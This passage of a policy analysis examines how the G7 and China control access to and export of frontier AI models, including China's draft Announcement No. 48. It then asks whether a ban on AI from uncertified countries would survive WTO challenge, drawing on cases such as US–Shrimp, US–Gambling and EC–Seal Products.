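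Neither the United States nor its allies published any conditions for partners to meet. European leaders appealed to common interests instead. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and America already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems, according to The National. Diplomats also argued that sharing models among allies would help keep China from catching up. These may be good reasons to trust an ally, but they are available to allies with weak regulators and not to neutral countries with excellent ones.

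A condition that a state could pass or fail would have to be more specific. The United States could ask, for example, whether a partner prosecutes people who misuse a model, makes companies check their customers, and protects any weights stored on its territory. The leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, as Bitter (2026) describes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Such standards would help countries compare test results, but they concern the models rather than the states that want to use them.

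### From Evian to October

After the United States lifted its order, foreign users no longer needed an exemption, and the scheme became much less urgent. Later talks were about testing models and sharing information.

On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them. A similar board for AI could publish a finding that a model was dangerous, but governments would still have to decide whether to keep the model out.

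The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and their chair's statement was more cautious. Akinai (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, reports that the statement supported working with developers on a voluntary basis and relied on existing bodies, including the network of national AI institutes and international standards organisations. The ministers discussed how developers could reduce risks at every stage, including before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs if a serious problem developed quickly, but did not decide to set one up. Akinai's account of the statement does not mention trusted partners.

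The existing schemes on the ministers' list include the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's leadership in 2023. Developers report publicly on how they follow an international code of conduct. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the second, in October 2026. The framework gives the G7 a common set of expectations and a public record for each developer. But developers write the reports themselves, and they do not lose access to any market if they file a bad report or none at all.

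The G7 countries therefore have several of the parts that certification needs: a code of conduct, institutes that are learning to test models together, and one member, the United States, that can cut off access to the best models in a day. But they have not connected these parts. The American decision in June did not depend on the code or on a joint test, so a country that did well on both would still have lost access. The trusted-partner idea, at least in the form that became public, was closer to a list of friendly countries than to a certificate.

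### China's Announcement No. 48

China already restricted exports of some AI technologies. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

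The magazine article *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* by Rong (2026) and a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describe the main limits in the draft:

| AI technology | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Models trained on what China classes as "core data" | Export banned |
| High-performance AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export banned |
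| Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class | Permission needed |
| Models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best | Permission needed |
| Designs for AI chips and fast connections for large computing clusters | Permission needed |

The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. A model falls under the fourth row of the table if it meets any one of the three criteria. The first is the same computing threshold that the abandoned Diffusion Rule set for model weights. Sharing a threshold could make it easier for the United States and China to agree on which models a treaty should cover. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower. The ranking criterion is less stable, because a model could drop out of the top ten when competitors improve,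 even though it is no less dangerous than before.

The draft defines exports differently from the American order. A ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Without a licence, a Chinese company could keep answering foreigners' questions through an app or a paid connection, a service BIS stopped Anthropic from providing. The company would need permission to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but could get a licence automatically to install it on its own cloud servers abroad.

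Open-weight models would remain largely unrestricted. The draft leaves out technology that is already public, and companies that publish weights in future would qualify for automatic licences, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. In Rong's examples, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but the draft would affect ERNIE most because it is the only closed model of the three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and meets the threshold through its ranking, but its weights are already public.

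Since 16 October, a company must register with the ministry before it sells ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under a foreign owner. The rule also covers deals that were already under way but not complete, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The company has to name the recipient and give the destination, intended use and expected value, but it does not have to pass a safety test. Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and then gone ahead with open releases and licences abroad.

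The rule on foreign owners may be partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developers moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong argues that the case helped push the government towards more systematic controls.

The ministry gives safety as one of its reasons, saying that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical systems and that AI must stay under human control (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The ban on exporting that technology fits this purpose. Automatic licences for open-weight releases fit it less well, because criminals can download those models too. The draft as a whole seems designed at least as much to keep valuable technology under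 Chinese control as to protect safety.

### A second supplier with its own conditions

Countries refused access by the United States and its allies can already get finished models elsewhere, which undermines a scheme that depends on their having no alternative. Suppose American models would be worth $500 million a year to a country, and meeting the conditions for access would cost it $200 million. It would gain $300 million by accepting. But if it could download a Chinese model worth $400 million to it, the American models would add only $100 million, less than the cost of the conditions, and it would do better to refuse.

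Announcement No. 48 leaves that alternative in place for now but gives the Chinese government more say over whether it continues. If China began to refuse licences for open releases, or its developers kept their best models closed, American conditions would become more effective. China could also set its own conditions. The ministry promises easier terms for certain exchanges among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country might gain by joining China's body instead of, or as well as, an American-led one.

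Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft's technical thresholds with American rules that sort countries by their relations with Washington. It expects the thresholds to serve as a reference for international rules. The contrast is partly fair, since the thresholds apply whatever the destination. But members of China's organisation get easier terms, so a country's treatment still depends partly on its affiliations.

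The commentary's better argument is that countries without leading developers could still do some of the safety testing, because training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips and testing one takes far fewer. They would need access to the model, though. In June the EU was seeking access to Mythos to study its implications, and the American order closed the model to foreign regulators along with everyone else.

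If the United States and China agreed on a standard, their separate controls could support it. Chinese companies must now register much of the information a regulator would need to enforce a ban on uncertified buyers. A country refused by both would have few good sources of new models, though it could still use those already published. But Bitter points out that the G7's framework excludes China, and in 2026 each government was using its controls mainly for national purposes.

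### Access or independence

America's allies responded to the June order by asking for access and talking about reducing their need for it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said that the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe had to catch up. The French hosts invited the head of an AI company from every G7 country, including those of Mistral in France and Synthesia in Britain, as well as the head of Sarvam AI in India. Bitter interprets this as a shared view that dependence on the United States is a liability.

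He lists several programmes meant to reduce that dependence, including the EU's InvestAI, France's PROQCIMA and Britain's ProQure, and puts the total at hundreds of billions of dollars. These programmes are weak evidence of the June order's effect, because InvestAI dates from February 2025 and PROQCIMA is older still and concerns quantum computers. The order probably strengthened the case for plans that governments already had. Models trained in Europe would still run mostly on American chips, for which many buyers need American licences.

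A threat to deny access will persuade a government to accept conditions only if accepting them makes denial less likely. Suppose a government believes it has a 25 per cent chance each year of losing access to American models, and that losing access would cost it $20 billion. Its expected loss is $5 billion a year, so it should spend $4 billion a year on its own models if that would avoid the whole loss. Now suppose that meeting certain safety conditions would cut the risk to 5 per cent, and the expected loss to $1 billion a year. The government should then accept the conditions if they cost less than $3 billion a year. If meeting them would leave the risk at 25 per cent, the government would gain nothing by accepting them and should build its own models.

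The June order belonged to the last kind. It came without warning, applied to allies and rivals alike, and ended because the American government reached an agreement with an American company. Thailand, by contrast, knew which 33 aviation failings it had to correct and could expect its red flag to be removed once it had. Europe had no equal substitute for the American models and asked for its access back. Over time, though, each unexplained withdrawal gives governments more reason to pay for a substitute, even a worse one, and governments that have one will be harder to influence through a certificate.

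## Whether world trade law would allow a ban on uncertified AI

A country that bars AI from uncertified countries may break promises it made when it joined the WTO. In a short legal appendix to the 2023 proposal for an IAIO, Trager and colleagues conclude that such bans are compatible with trade law "prima facie", or at first sight.

A hypothetical law can test that conclusion. Country A bars AI services from any country without an IAIO certificate, along with any goods made with AI from such a country. Country V has no certificate. Its firms sell three things in A: subscriptions to a chatbot, bedside monitors that run on a language model from V, and shirts from a factory that uses the chatbot to plan shifts. The law blocks all three, and V complains to the WTO. A panel, usually of three people, hears such complaints. Until the end of 2019, the losing side could appeal to a standing tribunal,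 the Appellate Body, and panels still follow most of its rulings.

### Whether AI is a good or a service

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Trager and colleagues admit that lawyers could dispute whether either applies to AI, since no WTO agreement mentions it. They assume that both do, citing a 2009 ruling against China. China had promised to open its market for distributing sound recordings, and the WTO's Appellate Body held that this included music sold over the internet, because the wording was general enough for its meaning to change over time. By the same reasoning, a promise made in the 1990s about data processing could cover a chatbot.

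WTO members have never agreed how to classify things that firms send electronically. They gave the question to their councils for goods and for services in 1998, and *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) reports that it is still open. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include services. Indonesia created a customs heading in 2018 for software and other digital goods that arrive online, but kept the duty at zero. The monitors and shirts are clearly goods. V's chatbot is probably a service, because users receive answers but not the program. A downloaded copy of the model is harder to classify.

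| What V sells | Agreement | Rules the ban would probably break |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | GATS | Equal treatment of trading partners, and market access if A promised it for this service |
| Monitors that run on V's model | GATT | Equal treatment, and the prohibition on import bans |
| Shirts from a factory that uses the chatbot | GATT | The same |

### What the ban would break

WTO members must give each other equal treatment, which trade lawyers call most-favoured-nation treatment. If A admits a product from one country, Article I of the GATT obliges it to admit the like product from every other member on the same terms. The GATS has a similar rule for services, which applies even to those that A never promised to open, unless A registered an exemption. A's law admits a chatbot from a certified country and refuses a similar one from V, so it probably breaks both rules. The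 EU's AI Act is easier to defend on this point because it sets the same requirements for suppliers from every country.

The United States wants to reform the equal-treatment principle, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). A looser principle would make laws like A's much easier to defend, but would also make it easier to pass off favouritism as safety policy.

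Article XI of the GATT forbids most bans on imports and exports. If A also refused to sell chips to V, it would break this article a second time.

The GATS is less strict, because a member must open only the services it has listed. The leading case is *US–Gambling*, in which Antigua and Barbuda, a base for many online betting firms, challenged three American federal laws against remote gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had listed gambling, apparently without meaning to. It also held that a complete ban on remote supply counts as a limit on the number of suppliers, which the GATS forbids in a listed sector. If A has listed data processing and a panel decides that this includes chatbots, the ban on V's chatbot breaks the same rule.

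At first sight, the bans break several rules, and A has to justify them under an exception. The conclusion that they are compatible at first sight therefore omits this step, which matters because the country that relies on an exception must prove that it applies.

### The exceptions for life, health and morals

Both agreements let members take measures necessary to protect human life, human health or public morals. An opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau, forbids such measures from discriminating arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or from being disguised restrictions on trade.

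WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, and how much it restricts trade. The complaining country can then propose a less restrictive alternative. The measure fails if the alternative is reasonably available and would protect people equally well.

Trager and colleagues think it is safe to assume that A's aim is important enough, and they are probably right. V might reply that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. But in its 2001 ruling on Canada's challenge to a French asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held that a government need not quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

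Public morals may be even easier to invoke. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on products from commercial seal hunts. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect the European public's moral concerns about animal welfare, and rejected Canada's argument that the panel first had to identify a risk to those morals. A could use this ground against chatbots that manipulate children, for example, but protecting life and health would be a better ground for a law against catastrophic risks.

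A's law is weakest on its contribution to the aim, at least for the shirts. Barring them removes no dangerous model from A and costs the developer very little. A would have to argue that the ban protects its people indirectly, by pressing V's government to regulate. It would also have to explain how customs officers could recognise such shirts, the problem that led the ozone treaty's members to drop a similar ban. The case for barring the monitors is much stronger, because the model is inside them and could harm a patient.

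V would then propose that A test each monitor, or accept an independent auditor's certificate for a particular developer. Both alternatives would restrict trade less than shutting out a whole country. A could reply that a test on a finished model doesn't show whether thieves could steal the weights, or whether V's regulator would stop the developer from training something more dangerous next year. This is a good answer for frontier models but a poor one for a small model that only summarises a patient's readings.

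V could not win merely by arguing that A should have negotiated first. The panel in *US–Gambling* had faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua, but the Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that talks with an uncertain result are not an alternative measure. The Appellate Body found the three US laws at issue necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order.

Trager and colleagues think controls that follow agreed standards would probably pass the necessity test if they reduce the risks effectively. That seems right for a narrow law. But the necessity test is only the first half of the exception, and the United States lost *US–Gambling* on the second.

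### A ban that depends on another country's laws

*US–Shrimp* is the closest precedent, because the United States was certifying countries. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, and American boats had to fit theirs with a device that lets turtles escape. A 1989 law barred shrimp from any country that the State Department had not certified. To be certified, a country had to impose a similar rule on its own boats. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

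In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a measure can qualify for an exception to trade rules even if it makes market access depend on another government's policy. It also accepted that a US law restricting shrimp imports to protect sea turtles came within the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, even though turtle-safe shrimp look the same as any other. That exception requires only that a measure relate to conservation. A country that banned uncertified AI and relied on the exception for protecting life or health would face a stricter test, because it would have to show that the ban was necessary.

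The American law still failed under the opening clause, for four main reasons:

- It demanded essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever the conditions in the other country.
- It shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the approved device.
- The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with others, and had given some of them three years to adapt and others four months.
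- Applicants had no hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

The United States kept the law but began to certify countries whose programmes were comparable in effectiveness to its own. It also admitted shrimp from uncertified countries if the boat had used a suitable device. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate a turtle agreement, but did not have to reach one.

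An IAIO could meet most of these conditions. Its outcome tests would leave countries free to use different laws. It could also offer hearings, written reasons and an appeal. A would need to make sure the IAIO provided these, because V would bring its complaint against A's law, and A could not defend a careless refusal by blaming the IAIO.

Careful developers in V are a harder problem. A would refuse a well-tested monitor solely because of where its model came from, much as the United States refused shrimp caught with the right nets. A could let such developers qualify individually. That would make the law easier to defend at the WTO, but they would then have less reason to press their government for reform. Someone would also have to inspect foreign firms directly, which the 2023 proposal is meant to avoid.

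A law can also fail because it exempts favoured producers. The EU lost *EC–Seal Products* under the opening clause because of an exemption for Inuit hunts. Greenland's Inuit benefited from the exemption, but the EU had not made comparable efforts to help Canada's Inuit use it. The exemption's criteria were also vague enough that they could let in products from hunts that were in fact commercial. In *US–Gambling*, an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic firms take remote bets, and the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign firms.

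The founders of an IAIO would probably want similar exemptions for allies with weak regulators. V would have a strong argument if its regulator were equally weak and it got no exemption. It would have another if A exempted its own start-ups from the licences that it expected V's firms to hold.

### Whether the IAIO's rules would be an international standard

The appendix also describes the proposed bans as legitimate under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which governs mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how producers make it. Such a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary. If it follows a relevant international standard and serves an aim such as safety, a panel presumes that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complaining country proves otherwise. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could set those standards.

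The agreement applies only to goods, so it would not cover V's chatbot subscriptions. It may not cover A's ban on the monitors either. In *EC–Seal Products* the Appellate Body overturned a finding that the EU's ban laid down product characteristics, and did not decide whether the ban regulated production methods. A rule about whether V's government supervises AI properly has even less to do with the characteristics of a monitor.

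If the agreement did apply, the IAIO's membership rules would matter. *US–Tuna II* (2012) concerned American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico preferred the definition used under a regional dolphin agreement and called it an international standard. The Appellate Body disagreed because the dolphin agreement was not open to all WTO members. New countries could join only by invitation, and existing members had to approve each invitation by consensus.

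An IAIO that began as a club of aligned states and chose its own members would probably fail in the same way. A's law could still be legal, but A would lose the presumption in its favour and would have to defend its standard on the merits. The founders could avoid this by opening the standard-setting work to every WTO member while keeping certification strict, since the proposal already treats these as separate jobs. But then V and its allies could help write the standard, and the IAIO would lose much of the speed of a small club.

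The content of the standard could be a problem even if the membership were not. Under the agreement, a standard sets rules for products or production methods. The IAIO's main standards would cover how governments should regulate, and only the parts about testing models or securing data centres would come close to that definition.

*US–Tuna II* also shows why one rule for all AI would be risky. The Appellate Body first found that the American label discriminated against Mexico, because its rules did not match the danger to dolphins in each fishery. It accepted the rules only in 2018, after the United States had adjusted them to those dangers. A country that bans uncertified AI would likewise do better to set strict conditions for frontier models and lighter ones for a monitor's software.

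### The security exception

Trager and colleagues also rely on Article XXI of the GATT, under which a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. But the action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", so A's own view that a ban is necessary doesn't seem to be enough. The appendix doesn't discuss whether a ban on uncertified AI would meet any of these conditions.

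A panel first interpreted the exception in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel held that it did have that power, as Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) explains, but it also found that Russia had acted during an emergency in international relations.

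The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. Russia won under a standard that gives a member wide freedom to choose its response once an emergency exists, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure could plausibly protect its security.

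In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. The United States invoked the security exception, arguing that a worldwide surplus of steel was an emergency. The panels rejected this argument in December 2022, holding that an emergency must be grave enough to seriously affect how states conduct their relations. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* explains that, under the panels' reasoning, a member has broad discretion about what is necessary, but one of the circumstances listed in the exception must actually exist.

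A's law would be hard to defend under this requirement because it applies in peacetime to every uncertified country, including friendly ones whose regulators are short of staff. If V had just used an AI model to attack A's power grid, A could probably justify barring V's AI, but a failed audit is not an emergency of that kind. A general certification law therefore fits the exceptions for life and health better than the security exception, which suits measures against a particular hostile state.

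An export ban on chips might fall under the article's clause on military supplies, since armed forces can use the same chips as companies. That argument is untested. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, members have so far invoked the article only for emergencies. The article also protects action that a member takes to meet its duties under the UN Charter, so it would cover the ban if the Security Council passed a resolution against selling chips to V. An audit by the IAIO would not provide this protection, because the IAIO is outside the UN.

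The United States rejects all of these rulings. On the day the steel reports came out, the Office of the US Trade Representative repeated its view that the WTO has no authority to review questions of national security (USTR 2022).

### A waiver like the one for diamonds

The members of an AI agreement could also ask the WTO for permission in advance. The main precedent is the Kimberley Process, which governments created to stop rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. Since 2003 its participants have traded rough diamonds only with one another and issued a certificate for each shipment. A country can take part only if its controls meet minimum requirements, so the scheme certifies both countries and goods.

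In May 2003 the WTO's General Council waived several GATT rules for this trade ban, including those on equal treatment and import bans. It said it was granting the waiver for legal certainty, without deciding whether the participants needed one. The waiver was temporary, and members have renewed it several times.

With a waiver, A would not have to prove necessity or satisfy the opening clause, but a waiver would be hard to get. Legally, three quarters of the members (125 of the present 166) can grant one, but in practice members decide by consensus, so V could block it. The diamond scheme got its waiver when few governments wanted to defend the sale of diamonds by rebels and the UN had already endorsed the scheme. A ban on uncertified AI could affect one of the world's largest economies, which would have strong reason to object.

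In March 2026, members could not agree even on the much smaller question of how long to extend a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They had renewed the promise regularly since 1998. At their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey wanted two years. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had accepted the longer extension. The other two blocked it, and the promise lapsed. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a General Council meeting in October also ended without a decision on the promise.

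### Digital trade after Yaoundé

The lapse has little effect on A's ban, because the promise covered only customs duties and members could not enforce it through WTO disputes. But the lapse does give A the option of charging a duty on AI services from uncertified countries instead of barring them, a narrower version of the tariff that Nordhaus tested for climate clubs. A would still have to justify treating V differently from certified countries. It would also have to work out what a chatbot's answer is worth, when it enters the country and where it comes from. Jose expects practical problems like these to be a serious obstacle to such duties for some time.

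Many governments have given up the option of charging e-commerce duties anyway. Twenty-three WTO members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, agreed not to charge them on one another, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). A separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce among 67 members contains a similar permanent commitment.

The 67 members want the WTO to adopt their agreement formally, but other members have blocked this. At the October meeting, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for acting as the agreement's depositary (the official who keeps the signed texts), and the EU defended her. Some participants are going ahead regardless. Switzerland is consulting the public on the agreement until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. A group of states could likewise start an AI agreement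 without the WTO's approval, but that agreement could not take away the WTO rights of states outside it.

Regional trade agreements could restrict how A checks foreign AI. In their 2018 trade agreement, the United States, Mexico and Canada promised not to demand a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import or sale. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, contains a narrower promise that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure.

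Suppose A and V were both parties to an agreement with the first kind of promise. A could not demand the source code of every AI product before it went on sale, although it could probably examine the code of one monitor after patients had been hurt. The promise may not cover model weights, because they are not human-readable code, but V could argue that they express an algorithm. Jurisdictional certification largely avoids this dispute, because V's own regulator would examine the code and the IAIO would audit the regulator.

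These two agreements also require the parties to treat one another's digital products equally, so V might have a second legal claim against the ban. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce has no source-code rule, partly because the United States withdrew its support for one in 2023 to keep more freedom to regulate technology companies.

### What a ruling is worth without an appeals body

If V won before a panel, A could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A panel's report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so an appeal now suspends it indefinitely. The United States did this with the steel rulings, as the law firm Wiley explains in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*.

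On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports the US complaint that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, with 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

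Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The EU, China, Japan and Britain take part, but the United States does not. China could therefore get a final ruling against a European ban on Chinese AI, but the United States could suspend any ruling against an American ban by appealing. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate against a country that blocks a case this way.

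Even a final ruling is a limited remedy. The WTO cannot strike down A's law, but it can let V retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade that V is losing. This does not cover losses during the case. If the ban costs V's firms $400 million a year and the case takes three years, V cannot recover that $1.2 billion through the WTO. Small countries also have little to retaliate with. The United States did not change its gambling laws to satisfy Antigua, which eventually won the right to suspend protection of American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year.

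Governments may still want a law that would survive a challenge. A ruling against the ban, even a suspended one, gives other countries a reason to call the ban protectionist and helps A's importers argue against it at home. A country with a small market has more to fear from retaliation than the United States does. A challenge may never come, though, if enough countries accept the scheme. No WTO member has brought a case against the ozone treaty's trade ban, probably because almost every country joined the treaty.
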